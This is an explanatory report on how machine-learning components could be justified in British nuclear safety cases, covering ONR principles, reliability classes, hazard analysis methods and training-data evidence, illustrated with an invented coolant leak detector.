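# Uncertainty in the safety justification of machine learning in nuclear plants

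## What a nuclear safety justification must show, and where machine learning strains it

In machine learning, an algorithm fits a model to data, so nobody writes out the rules the finished program follows. Nuclear companies are interested in using it to inspect components, predict maintenance needs, guide robots through contaminated buildings and advise control-room staff. Before using equipment that could affect safety, the company that holds the site licence (the licensee) must show by analysis and evidence that the equipment is safe enough. In Great Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether the licensee has done so. The methods behind that judgement are poorly suited to components that learn their behaviour from data, because they were developed for valves, relays and conventional software, whose intended behaviour is written down.

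So far the problem has been mostly prospective. ONR (2024) reported in April that nobody in the British civil nuclear sector was yet using AI to deliver a critical safety or security function, although other early uses had begun. The named deployments are robots. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the regulator, gives as one example the first autonomous radiation survey of a former alpha laboratory at Sellafield, the large nuclear site in north-west England. The survey came out of the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear research programme, whose robots have since been used in nuclear facilities in Britain and abroad. No reactor depends on a survey robot for protection.

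Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, finished in March 2026, still describes most nuclear uses of AI as possibilities. Image analysis could flag anomalies in inspection data, models might predict maintenance needs or tune control settings, and language models could summarise plant data for operators. Many proposals concern design and maintenance, where the output may be easier to check. AI may also reach safety equipment indirectly, since Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models, though this is ordinary code that an engineer can read.

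Advising operators during a fault is about as close to a safety function as any of the proposed uses. In an invented example, a licensee wants to install a detector for reactor coolant leaks. Every second, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) takes readings such as pressure, temperature, flow and humidity from forty sensors and sorts them into "leak" or "no leak". If the result is "leak", a warning appears in the control room. The operators decide what to do, and the classifier controls nothing. Because real leaks are rare, the supplier trained it on simulated leaks, along with records of normal running. The licensee wants to claim that it misses at most 1 leak in 100.

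### The safety case and the principles behind it

That claim would go into a safety case, the documented argument, with evidence, that a plant or system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard site licence requires the licensee to have an adequate one. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, describes a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. For the leak detector, the claim is the miss rate. The argument might be that the detector missed very few leaks in a test on a fair sample of them. The evidence would be the test records and whatever shows that the sample was fair. An assessor can accept the records and still doubt that the sample was fair.

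ONR has recently been trying to make safety cases less unwieldy. Colin Tait, a deputy director there, said in ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that new guidance should return them to their original purpose as a practical tool for managing risk.

Inspectors judge a safety case against the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs). Most of the SAPs are guidance rather than law, and a licensee may take another route if it reaches an equivalent level of safety. The underlying law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". ONR treats this as equivalent to reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means weighing the remaining risk against the burden of reducing it further. The depth of the demonstration should grow with the hazard, so a warehouse camera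 needs a less detailed safety case than a reactor trip system.

ONR (2025) announced a review of the SAPs in September 2025 and planned to publish the new edition in summer 2026, but the date slipped. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), consultation on the draft ran from 27 July to 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026. Until it does, the edition in force is ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), with revisions from January 2020. The draft is much shorter and sets its expectations at a higher level. It also replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems", to include programmable chips as well as software, as the consultation paper explains (ONR, 2026). The new principle for such systems does not mention learned components.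 The draft does cover the use of AI to help write a safety case. When a licensee uses AI in this way, the case's owner should check the output and tell the reader if its influence was substantial.

### Safety classes and the reliability that goes with them

ONR starts with safety functions, which are what the plant must achieve to be safe, and then looks at equipment. For a reactor, the fundamental safety functions are controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core and confining radioactive material. The licensee sorts its functions into categories A, B and C, according to how bad a failure would be and how likely the plant is to need the function. It then gives each piece of equipment a class based on how much the function depends on it.

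ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025) gives each class a range of reliability. For standby equipment, the measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that the equipment fails when a safety function is needed.

| Class | Typical role | Usual pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principal means of delivering a Category A function | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
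| 2 | Significant contributor to a Category A function, or principal means of delivering a Category B function | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Any other contributor to a safety function | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |

For equipment that runs all the time the numbers are the same, read as failures per year.

Every coolant leak is a demand on the leak detector, so the licensee is claiming a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 100, which is on the boundary between Class 2 and Class 3. The class follows from the function, so the licensee can't choose a less demanding class by making a weaker reliability claim. If the claimed figure doesn't match the class, ONR expects an explanation. The figure covers only the detector, not whether operators notice the warning, believe it and act. It also measures only missed leaks, not false alarms, so a useless detector that gave a warning every second would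 still meet the claim.

ONR separates safety systems, which act in response to a fault, from safety-related systems, which do an operational job that also benefits safety. The leak detector looks safety-related, since the draft SAPs' examples of such systems include indications that might inform operators' actions. That classification brings only limited leniency. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR's guide for inspectors assessing software, limits reliability claims for computer-based systems to a pfd of about 0.3 unless the licensee can robustly justify something better. ONR also tells inspectors to be wary when a licensee claims a combined pfd much better than 1 in 10 for the safety-related computers in a single fault sequence. In that case, the inspector should consider treating each computer as a full safety system. The leak detector's pfd of 1 in 100 is low enough for both provisions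 to apply.

ONR also considers 1 in 10,000 the lowest pfd that anyone can justify with current techniques for a single computer-based safety system, although Class 1 extends to 1 in 100,000. The limit exists because complex software is hard to assess with the usual reliability methods, not because of machine learning, and ONR's sources for it include a report from 1998.

### The two parts of a software justification

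To claim anything better than 0.3, a licensee normally builds a justification in two parts. One part, production excellence, is the demonstration that the developers built and tested the system well, from the first specification to the commissioned equipment. It covers whether they applied accepted technical standards, worked under a modern quality management system and tested every system function. People who did not work on the specification or design validate the system before it goes to site.

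Independent confidence-building measures are a separate examination of the finished product. A team independent of the supplier checks the final software, preferably by different methods from the supplier's, retraces the design and production work, and assesses the test programme. If the team finds a significant number of faults, ONR says the licensee must correct them, go back through the production process to establish that similar errors did not arise elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

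Adelard found several possible readings of how the two parts fit together, but under all of them both parts depend on a specification. Developers verify each stage against requirements from the stage before, and the independent team traces the tests back to the same requirements. A conventional low-pressure alarm might have a one-page specification that requires it to sound if two of three gauges read below a set value for two seconds. Everyone involved can check the finished device against that page.

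### What stands in for the specification

The leak detector has no such page. It contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Its designers can write down its purpose, its sensors and its required miss rate, but they use machine learning because they cannot write down which combinations of forty readings mean "leak".

Much of what a specification would have contained is implicit in the data. Developers fit the model to training data, in which, for a classifier like this one, each example carries a label giving the right answer. During training they check progress against validation data, which they often draw from the same source. They then measure the finished model on test data, which should be completely independent of the rest. (The vocabulary clashes here. In ONR's software guide "validation" means testing the whole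 integrated system against its requirements, so an engineer and a data scientist can agree that validation is complete and mean different things.)

Test results predict the detector's performance in the plant only to the extent that the test data resemble the data it will receive there. A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs it receives in use, with their frequencies. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. If maintenance staff replace ten of the forty sensors with a newer type that responds faster, they cause a distribution shift even though the detector's software has not changed.

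Licensees also have to decide whether the model may change after installation. A pre-trained model is fixed before use, while a continuously learning model keeps adjusting itself to new data, which helps when conditions drift. To use a continuously learning model, the licensee would have to show that every change the model could make to itself is safe, which Adelard thinks is likely to be infeasible in most cases. The SAPs also rule out any ready means of altering a safety system's configuration, logic or data, except through secured maintenance provisions under strict administrative control. The leak detector is therefore a fixed model. Even a fixed model will probably need an update at some point, and Adelard warned in its 2021 review for ONR that any retraining means repeating most of the testing.

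### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

If the leak detector's true miss rate is 1 in 100, a test on 100 independent leaks would show no misses about 37% of the time, one miss about 37% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. A detector that misses 1 leak in 50 would still have no misses in the same test about 13% of the time. This chance variation matters less as the number of tests grows. ONR allows for it by treating most pfd figures as conservative estimates, at a confidence level of 95 to 99%.

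The simulator behind the test might represent every leak as a sudden fall in pressure, while real leaks at this plant begin as slow seepage that first shows up as humidity. The detector could then pass ten thousand simulated leaks and miss most of the real ones. More tests from the same simulator would only increase confidence in the wrong estimate. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Reducing it takes a different kind of evidence, such as records of real leaks, trials on a physical rig or better physics in the simulator.

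An assessor can express lack of knowledge as doubt, which is the probability they assign to a safety claim being false, for instance because an assumption behind it is wrong. This probability is a judgement, and two competent assessors may well disagree on it. In the draft SAPs, ONR expects the safety case to identify the uncertainties and offset them with appropriate conservatism. For example, a licensee whose tests suggest 1 miss in 500 might claim only 1 in 100. Whether a factor of five is enough depends on what might be wrong with the tests, and an assessor cannot learn that from the tests themselves.

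These difficulties predate machine learning. ONR prefers to justify software mainly by deterministic methods, meaning analysis of the design and code, with statistical testing in support. In its 2021 review for ONR, Adelard pointed out that even the deterministic approach involves uncertain analyses and judgements, so its conclusion is uncertain too. There is also little theory connecting the techniques to failure probabilities. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, may find no faults, but there is no accepted way to derive a pfd of 1 in 1,000 from that result. The experts who write standards rely instead on their experience of the systems they have assessed. They have almost no such experience with learned components, and because older standards seldom give reasons for their requirements, it is hard to work out equivalent requirements for these components.

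### Sound principles, unsettled evidence

Adelard concluded in 2021 that the SAPs are strong and still apply, but that the guidance beneath them needs interpretation and additional reasoning before it can be applied meaningfully to machine learning. It was more critical on human factors. After reviewing three of ONR's guides, it found the principles generally unchallenged but saw "many uncertainties" in the analyses and processes used to meet them. It made a possible exception of the principle that designers should minimise dependence on human action, because this may rest on an unstated assumption that engineered systems are more trustworthy than people.

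The "many uncertainties" remark covers only human factors, but the same distinction between a principle and the means of showing compliance appears elsewhere in the review. It is the central distinction for machine learning in nuclear plants. A licensee can agree with every principle and still have no accepted way to show that it has met them.

Under fundamental principle FP.4, licensees must show that they effectively understand and control the hazards of their site, and nobody proposes to exempt AI. Adelard distinguished understanding why a product took an action from understanding it well enough to predict what it will do with a given input. An engineer can gain both kinds of understanding of the low-pressure alarm from one page. With the leak detector, the reasons lie in a large set of fitted numbers. Testing every input to learn how it will behave is not feasible either, because if each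 of the forty sensors can report 100 distinct levels, there are 10⁸⁰ possible inputs at any one instant. Adelard judged in 2021 that neither kind of understanding was feasible for most commercial AI products.

In its 2024 policy paper, ONR partly relaxed its position by making the explanation it expects proportionate to the safety claim. Where conventional measures already control the risk, the licensee need only show that a failure of the AI could not lead to a bad outcome. If the plant had good conventional leak alarms and the licensee made no safety claim for the new detector, there would be much less need to understand how the detector works, but that need returns if the licensee claims 1 in 100 for it.

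Demonstrating reliability is a separate difficulty. Under Principle ERL.1, a reliability claim depends on the item's novelty, relevant experience in its proposed environment, and uncertainties in operating conditions, data and design methods. The leak detector does poorly on all of these because it is new, real leaks are too rare to provide much experience, and its design method is training on simulations. Where reliability data are lacking, ONR falls back on case-by-case analysis, which includes a review of comparable precedents, but there are few for the detector. Adelard considered the demand for substantiated reliability entirely appropriate for machine learning. The evidence has to be different, however, because a computer running a fixed model is strictly deterministic, but its behaviour looks random over groups of similar inputs. It might, for example, be right on 80% of images of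 traffic lights. Claims about such behaviour need statistics, and probably more testing than a conventional device would.

Under principle ESS.27, production excellence includes a comprehensive testing programme "formulated to check every system function". The low-pressure alarm has a handful of functions, and a tester can try each one just above and just below the set value. The leak detector nominally has a single function, to detect leaks, but checking it once proves almost nothing. Adelard gave two reasons why testing from the outside cannot adequately cover systems with complex inputs. Sampling the inputs would take an unfeasibly large number of tests, and a learned classifier's output often changes abruptly with small changes in input, so a pocket of wrong answers can sit between two test cases that both passed. An engineer who tests a conventional gauge at 10 and 20 bar can usually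 trust it at 15, but making the same inference for a learned component needs separate justification. Adelard also left open the question of how to check a specification that is embedded in the training data.

The 2026 draft omits the phrase about checking every system function. ONR instead asks for appropriate standards, an effective quality management system, and independent assessment whose extent varies with the reliability claimed. In theory, a learned component can meet these requirements more easily, but the draft does not say how much testing is enough. ONR leaves that to the software guide, which is due for a major review in December 2026.

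## Finding the ways a learned component can fail

Before asking how often the leak detector fails, an assessor needs to know how it can fail and what would follow. Hazard analysis is meant to identify both. Engineers model the system, list the ways each part can deviate from its intended behaviour, and trace each deviation to its causes and consequences. The results help them decide which safeguards the plant needs and which conditions to test, so a failure they overlook will probably go untested.

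### Three ways to look for hazards

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst first lists the ways each part of a system can fail, then works out how each failure affects the rest of the system. The low-pressure alarm sounds when two of its three gauges read low. If one gauge sticks at a high reading, the other two can still set off the alarm, but if two stick, it cannot sound. The analyst can work out both results from the one-page specification alone.

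A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks at what passes between the parts. A team goes through a drawing of the plant and applies guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to each flow or signal. When the team applies "less" to the flow in a cooling pipe, it asks what could reduce the flow, what would happen next and what would prevent harm. The guidewords are crude on purpose, to push the team to consider deviations it might otherwise miss.

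System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method from Nancy Leveson at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes its usual steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure (who or what controls each process, and with what feedback), identify unsafe control actions, and look for their causes. The control structure can include training, human oversight and government regulation as well as machinery. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021), which covers nuclear instrumentation and control, lists four kinds of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to act when it should, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue for too long or too short a time.

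In the leak detector's control structure, the operators are the controllers and the classifier is one of their sources of feedback. Leaving a leaking pipe in service would be one unsafe control action. Competent operators could do that because they received no warning, because they disbelieved a warning, or because a procedure required them to wait.

The 2021 framework then combines the unsafe control actions with a fault tree, a diagram showing the combinations of failures that could cause an unwanted event. Engineers can use the tree to calculate the event's probability if they know the probability of each failure at the bottom.

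### Where the analysis breaks down

Engineers can model the plant around a learned component using ordinary methods. They can also trace the consequences of a wrong output from the leak detector, because everything downstream of the classifier is conventional: a display, a procedure and a crew. The component itself is harder to analyse, because many hazard-analysis techniques require analysts to know how each component responds to its inputs and every way it can fail. Adelard wrote in its March 2026 characterisation report that, for an AI component, both kinds of knowledge are typically lacking and impossible to derive.

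"Failure" is hard to define here. A failure is a departure from required behaviour, and the leak detector has no specification that sets out the required behaviour for every input. Even for a seemingly yes-or-no question like whether a pipe leaks, someone has to decide whether a weeping valve counts. Suppose the people who labelled the simulated data treated any loss below one litre a minute as "no leak". A classifier that gives no warning of a leak of half a litre a minute is then right by the training data but may be wrong by the operators' understanding. Adelard considers mismatches between the stated requirements and the training data likely. It also regards the notion of a "fault" inside an AI component as contestable, and uses "error" for any behaviour that does not meet the design intent.

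Analysts cannot trace that intent to behaviour either. In conventional software, an analyst can find out how a stuck gauge would be handled by following the requirements to the relevant code. Analysts cannot follow the leak detector's requirements to its fitted numbers in the same way. Adelard judges it infeasible to trace a bad input through a complex model to its effect on the output.

Experiments can replace some of the missing reasoning. Engineers can take a recording, freeze one sensor's signal and run the classifier on the result. If each of the forty sensors can fail in five ways (stuck, high, low, drifting or noisy), there are 200 single failures, 19,500 pairs and more than 1.2 million triples for just one leak and plant state. The licensee could easily test all the single failures, and should, but each result would hold only for the recordings used. Retraining would put even those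 results in doubt, since it can change the model's behaviour on any input. Adelard warns that an update may mean repeating the hazard analysis as well as the tests.

Adelard also expects more unexpected behaviour from a learned component when other components have failed, because the training data contain few such conditions. This is awkward for hazard analysis, which largely examines what happens when something else has gone wrong.

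Some wrong outputs look just like right ones. A language model that summarises plant data can produce a fluent sentence that names the wrong valve. When the leak detector misses a leak, the display shows "no leak", just as it does when there is no leak.

These problems undermine any claim to have found all the hazards, but how badly depends on what the component can output. The leak detector can show only "leak" or "no leak", so a team can list its wrong outputs with some confidence: a missing warning, a false one, a late one, a flickering one or no output at all. Adelard makes a similar allowance for components whose outputs are limited in scope. The team still cannot list all the conditions that would produce each wrong output. For the language model, even the list of wrong outputs is open-ended. A robot that plans its own actions can also produce a correct but unconventional plan that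 looks like a failure and prompts someone to intervene.

### Four guidewords applied to the leak detector

A HAZOP team might record these rows for the leak detector:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (warning) | Coolant leaks while the display shows "no leak" | The leak begins as slow seepage, which the simulator never produced | Operators carry on until another instrument reveals the loss |
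| Late (warning) | The warning appears 40 minutes after the leak starts | The classifier responds only when pressure falls | Operators have less time to isolate the pipe |
| More (warnings) | Warnings appear when there is no leak | Humidity rises after a change in ventilation | Operators start to discount the warnings |
| Other than (the true reading) | A humidity sensor sticks at a dry value | Ordinary sensor fault | Unknown until someone tests it |

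The licensee's claim of 1 miss in 100 concerns the "no" row. The team can work out the consequence of a miss properly, but the cause it lists is only the one it happened to think of.

The "late" row of the hazard analysis shows that the claim has no time limit, so it is unclear whether a warning after 40 minutes counts as a miss. The licensee can supply this missing part of the specification by working out how quickly operators need to isolate a leak and adding that time to the requirement.

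Even a low rate of false warnings matters because the classifier produces a result every second, about 31.5 million a year. If it is wrong once in every 100,000 results during normal running, it will give about 315 false results a year, although some may merge into a single warning. Real leaks are so rare that the crew could see hundreds of false warnings for each genuine one. Adelard warns that operators may come to ignore a sensor with many false positives, even when an alarm is genuine. The crew could then miss a leak that the classifier had detected.

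The stuck sensor is a routine fault. The team could read its effect on the low-pressure alarm from the specification, but they would need to run trials to find its effect on the classifier, which might differ from one leak to another.

### Analysing more than the model

Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in the AI component alone, so it proposes to analyse the "AI-modulated system". That system includes the people, data, equipment and development work that shape the component's behaviour. For the leak detector, the analysis would cover the simulator, the people who labelled its data, the maintenance staff who replace sensors and the operators who receive the warnings.

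The analysts first decide where to draw the system's boundary, then model the system from several viewpoints, because each brings out different problems. Adelard suggests architecture diagrams, analyses of the operators' tasks and roles, a supply-chain analysis and a control structure of the kind used in STPA. The analysts challenge each model with guidewords, decide which risks to accept, and set the conditions for repeating the work. For the leak detector, two of these analyses might reveal problems that a diagram of the classifier would not. The supply-chain analysis might show that the sensor manufacturer can change its firmware without telling the classifier's supplier. The task analysis might show that the operator who should check a warning would also be dealing with every other alarm that a leak sets off.

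*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States, describes a hazard that a narrow boundary could hide. An AI system analyses maintenance data for a turbine and identifies work that the plant could cut. The AI system performs no safety function, but less maintenance could cause more spurious turbine trips, followed by reactor trips that place extra demands on the safety systems.

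Adelard also wants a catalogue of known AI failure patterns, or "pathologies", with accompanying guidewords. In its scheme, causes in the data, algorithm or software lead to an unwanted behaviour, which may or may not have observable symptoms. In one illustration, a model meant to find anomalies in radiographs might instead detect the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive examples.

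An analyst who knew that pattern would ask what else distinguishes the leak detector's two classes of data. The leaks came from a simulator and the records of normal running came from the plant, so the classifier could score well by separating simulated signals from real ones, without responding to leaks at all. It might then never give a warning in service, where every signal is real. Testing it on more simulated leaks would not reveal the flaw, but a catalogue that prompted the analyst's question could help the licensee avoid installing a useless detector.

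The catalogue is still a proposal, and Adelard lists building it as a research task. Adelard expects new patterns to emerge as the technology spreads, and incident records could supply some of them. It wants criteria for deciding whether an analysis has covered enough patterns, but gives none. It also leaves open how far HAZOP and similar methods can be applied to these systems and how they would need to be adapted. In a companion document, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), Adelard recommends a theoretical hazard-analysis exercise during work on the lowest-risk systems. It considers the nuclear industry to be early in the first of three phases.

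A useful trial would give several teams the same system with known defects planted in it, and let only some of them use the catalogue. If those teams found no more defects than the others, the catalogue would be of little use. Even a good catalogue could not show that a list of hazards is complete, because it contains only patterns that someone has already seen.

### What published analyses have found

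Kwon, Kim and Koo (2020), in *Application of STPA Methodology to Safety Analysis of Operation Automation System*, analysed a system under development at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute to automate reactor start-up and shutdown. Most of the system follows rules based on operating procedures. A neural network handles the formation of a steam bubble in the pressuriser (the vessel that regulates coolant pressure), a stage in which operators' practice varies.

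Kwon and colleagues named four losses: injury, contamination, equipment damage and lost generation. Four of their five hazards are plant conditions or events, such as excessive reactor temperature. The fifth is "AI software failure", the only one for which they derived unsafe control actions in depth. Listing it as a hazard is odd, because a hazard in STPA is a dangerous state of the system and a software failure is a possible cause of one. They linked AI software failure only to equipment damage and lost generation, although a faulty start-up controller could presumably cause excessive reactor temperature, which they linked to all four losses. It is also unclear what "failure" means for a network that does a job on which experienced operators differ.

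Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues at the consultancy Mott MacDonald studied the handover of control between an operator and an AI system in small modular reactors. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (2025), they applied STPA to seven generic control actions, such as the machine's request for the human to take over. They found that this request might come too late, after the process had reached a critical phase. An operator might also take over without understanding the current state of the plant, or hand control back despite signs that the machine should not have it. As a precedent, they cite a 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One, in which an incomplete transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual control led to excessive power within about 40 seconds.

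These findings are specific enough to design against, though most would apply to any automatic controller. Mascherona and colleagues give much broader causes for errors in the AI software, including wrong requirements, incomplete training data and misread sensor noise. They assume from the start that AI is suitable in principle.

Work outside the nuclear industry has had the same limitation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed uses of the method on systems with machine learning and found that, in every study, the smallest unit of analysis was a whole component. The paper proposes an extended method, DeepSTPA. Its case studies include an automatic emergency braking system based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

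In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) at Idaho National Laboratory studied a machine-learning control system for EBR-II, an experimental reactor. They introduced drift into a coolant temperature signal and examined its effect on the temperature that a learned model predicted at the centre of the fuel. Tracing the effect of the leak detector's stuck sensor would need this kind of experiment. They describe their analyses as demonstrations of method that do not fully reflect any specific digital control system.

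None of this shows whether different teams would find the same hazards. Jung, Heo and Yoo (2022) say in *A formal approach to support the identification of unsafe control actions* that STPA depends totally on the analysts' experience and their ability to construct the control structure. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of separate teams analysing the same learned component for a nuclear plant. The Korean and Mott MacDonald studies cannot be used for this comparison because they covered different systems.

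A licensee could make its own comparison by having two teams search for hazards separately. Suppose each team finds 20. If 18 hazards are on both lists, a standard estimate puts the total at 20 × 20 ÷ 18, or about 22, which is as many as the teams have found between them. If only 5 are on both lists, the estimate is 80, and the teams have found 35. The formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the teams' searches are independent. Both teams will tend to miss the obscure hazards, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. A large overlap would therefore be only mildly reassuring, but a small one would be strong evidence that the list is incomplete.

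With language models, repeating an analysis could take little work. Shorthill and colleagues used GPT-4 to carry out the steps of STPA for one channel of a reactor protection system. But repeated runs of one model would miss the same kinds of failure, and the overlap between their results would make the list of failures look more complete than it is.

### Grading the confidence required

In a paper that sets no requirements, the three regulators sort AI uses by how much a failure would matter and how autonomous the AI is. Where failure could significantly affect safety but people can check the output before acting on it, the regulators want a robust verification process. AI that helps to design or maintain safety systems might fall into this group. Where there isn't time to check, as with AI-optimised control and protection, either the AI must work properly or more robust systems must compensate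 when it fails. Where failure would have minimal effect on safety, developers may have more flexibility, especially if people remain closely involved.

Adelard's route map grades autonomy more finely. It rates systems that provide information or advice as low risk, those with limited control as medium and fully autonomous ones as high. These are relative ratings, and Adelard cautions that an advisory system could still pose a high risk if it misled operators about a critical decision. A separate grading combines the impact of a failure with whether anyone would notice it:

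| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is "detectable" if operators or conventional monitors and guards (devices that limit a component's outputs) would probably notice it when it happened or soon after.

The leak detector rates as low risk on autonomy. Operators can identify a false warning by investigating and finding no leak, but a missed leak may go unnoticed until another instrument reveals the loss. The detector is therefore medium risk if a miss has a minor impact on safety functions, and high risk if the impact is significant. The three-regulator scheme is less helpful here because it relies on people checking outputs before they act, and they have no reason to check when there is no warning. An assessor should therefore grade the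 detector on its missed leaks.

The grade also depends on the analysis it is supposed to guide. Adelard acknowledges that a component may be difficult to place in the table before a full system hazard analysis. Until that analysis is done, the cautious course is to treat failures as undetectable unless the licensee can show how someone would notice them.

A high grade may be a reason to choose something simpler. The three regulators point to engineering standards that favour the simplest possible technology, with the fewest unknown failure modes. If a humidity alarm with a fixed set value would catch most of the same leaks, its few, well-understood failure modes would be a reason to prefer it.

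Neither scheme accounts for how often the component fails. A detector that misses 1 leak in 50 gets the same grade as one that misses 1 in 5,000. Adelard left frequency out because it may be hard to determine for AI, particularly for failures on inputs unlike the training data, and because retraining can change it. The regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. An assessor can use the grade to decide how much evidence to demand for the claim of 1 miss in 100. But a fault tree for the plant would still need a failure probability for the classifier, which hazard analysis cannot provide.

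## Judging the development process and the training data

Hazard analysis doesn't supply a failure probability for ordinary software either, so licensees argue largely from how the developers worked. As ONR explains in its software guide, developers who follow good practice avoid many errors, remove many of those they make, and design the system to tolerate some of the rest. Suppose a programmer codes the low-pressure alarm to sound when three gauges read low instead of the specified two. A reviewer with the specification can see the mistake, and the programmer can correct one line and repeat the few tests that depend on it.

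ONR expects compensating activities that target any weaknesses in the development process. The licensee can't also count this work as an independent check. For example, if the licensee ran a static analysis tool to make up for poor code reviews, the independent team could also use static analysis, but with a different tool.

It is hard to say how much all this improves reliability. In its 2021 review for ONR, Adelard separated techniques that give evidence of a property, such as response time, from those that look for defects. Removing twenty defects probably improves a program, but the count doesn't show how many remain or how often the plant will trigger them. Adelard also pointed out that a standard can recommend a practice that is good policy on average but gives little evidence about a particular system. Diversity in software development, for instance, increases reliability on average,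 but someone has to evaluate the specific system to learn whether, and by how much, it improved.

### How the two parts add up

ONR requires both parts of the justification to be sound, although a stronger case on one side may reduce what it expects on the other. It is less clear what each part is supposed to prove. In the 2021 review for ONR, Adelard noted, admitting to pedantry, that the principles ask for a comprehensive testing programme without saying that the tests should succeed. It found three ways to read the arrangement:

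- **Two full assessments.** Production excellence establishes that the software is fit for purpose, and the independent measures establish it again by different means. Confidence grows because the two are unlikely to miss the same things.
- **One full assessment and a targeted one.** Production excellence establishes fitness. The independent team studies that evidence, decides where it looks weak and concentrates there.
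- **A process review and one full assessment.** Production excellence shows only that the process and its documents are excellent. The case for fitness rests on the independent measures.

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. Suppose the production evidence leaves an assessor with 10% doubt that the software is fit for purpose, and the independent checks would expose 80% of unfit systems and never reject a fit one. Of 100 such systems, 10 would be unfit and the checks would catch 8. That would leave 2 unfit systems among the 92 that pass, or about 2% doubt.

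| Reading | Doubt before independent checks | What the checks can expose | Doubt if they find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full assessments | 10% | 80% of unfit systems | About 2% |
| Full assessment plus targeted checks | 10%, of which 7 points concern sensor handling | 90% of sensor-handling problems, nothing else | About 4% |
| Process review plus full assessment | 30%, because a good process is only indirect evidence | 80% of unfit systems | About 8% |

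The ranking depends on the numbers used. Targeted checks would do best if nearly all of the assessor's doubts concerned one area. Adelard recommended that ONR model the readings under a range of assumptions to find out when each gives better regulatory outcomes.

Much also depends on what the independence is for. Adelard could not tell whether it was meant to guard against faulty tools, a shared mindset, organisational failure or doubts about the underlying theory. An independent team assessing the leak detector could use its own staff and software but take its test leaks from the supplier's simulator. If the simulator never produces slow seepage, the team will miss the same problem as the supplier. If the team's checks expose only 20% of unfit systems, 8 would remain among the 98 that pass, and two full assessments would reduce the doubt from 10% to about 8%.

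### What changes when the behaviour is learned

Adelard expects AI components to go through the same two-part justification as other software, but sees difficulties with both parts. One difficulty is that good practice is unsettled. Developers often find the best configuration of a model by experiment, and their methods vary with the algorithm, the data and their resources. Any written account of good practice may soon be out of date. ONR aims to agree the techniques for a bespoke system early and fix them for the project's duration, which suits a field that changes slowly. Its draft principles also call for standards that "reflect international consensus", but there isn't yet much consensus on learned components.

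Experimenting with many versions of a model can also make the chosen one look better than it is, and a conventional code review would not reveal this. Suppose the supplier trains 20 versions of the leak detector, each of which misses 1 leak in 50 on average, and tests them all on the same 100 leaks. Any one version has a 13% chance of a perfect score. If the results were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one version scored perfectly, and the supplier would naturally pick that one. The real chance is lower because versions tested on the same leaks tend to fail together. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the supplier tried and whether it used the final test data to choose between them. If it did, the licensee needs fresh test data.

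A more basic problem is that developers can't remove faults one at a time. If the leak detector misses slow seepage, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The supplier can add examples of seepage to the training data, or change the algorithm, and train again. Retraining can change the model's behaviour on any input, and developers can predict its effects only for the simplest models. Adelard therefore thinks retraining is likely to introduce new errors. For example, the original detector might miss 20 leaks in a test of 1,000 and the retrained one only 12, but 7 of those 12 might be leaks that the original caught.

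This undermines the usual reason for trusting a good process, which is that each stage removes mistakes made in earlier ones. Adelard concludes that compliance with a standard might bring limited benefit for most machine-learning models, even if a suitable standard existed. The same problem complicates ONR's remedy for a poor independent assessment, in which the licensee re-examines the production process for similar errors, because a model may miss a leak even if nobody made a mistake at any step.

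#### When earlier evidence lapses

If an engineer changes the set value of the low-pressure alarm, an impact analysis can show which tests to repeat. After retraining a learned component, the supplier will probably have to repeat every test because, as Adelard notes, even the order of the training examples can significantly affect the model.

Evidence can also become outdated when the model has not been retrained. After a distribution shift, such as one caused by a change of sensors, the licensee has to show that the old data are still suitable or update the model. Adelard wants operators to decide in advance how they will detect such changes, and suggests that keeping the evidence up to date may be feasible only where they expect very few. If revalidating the leak detector takes six months and the plant makes a relevant change every four months, the safety case will always lag behind the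 installed system.

#### What process evidence can still do

Much conventional practice remains useful. The program that runs the model is ordinary software, and static analysis can prove that it has no run-time errors, such as division by zero. Strict configuration control matters more than usual because the supplier must record the data, the training program and its settings as well as the code. An independent team could test those records by repeating the training from the archive. Failure to reproduce the installed model would show that the records were incomplete or the process was not under control.

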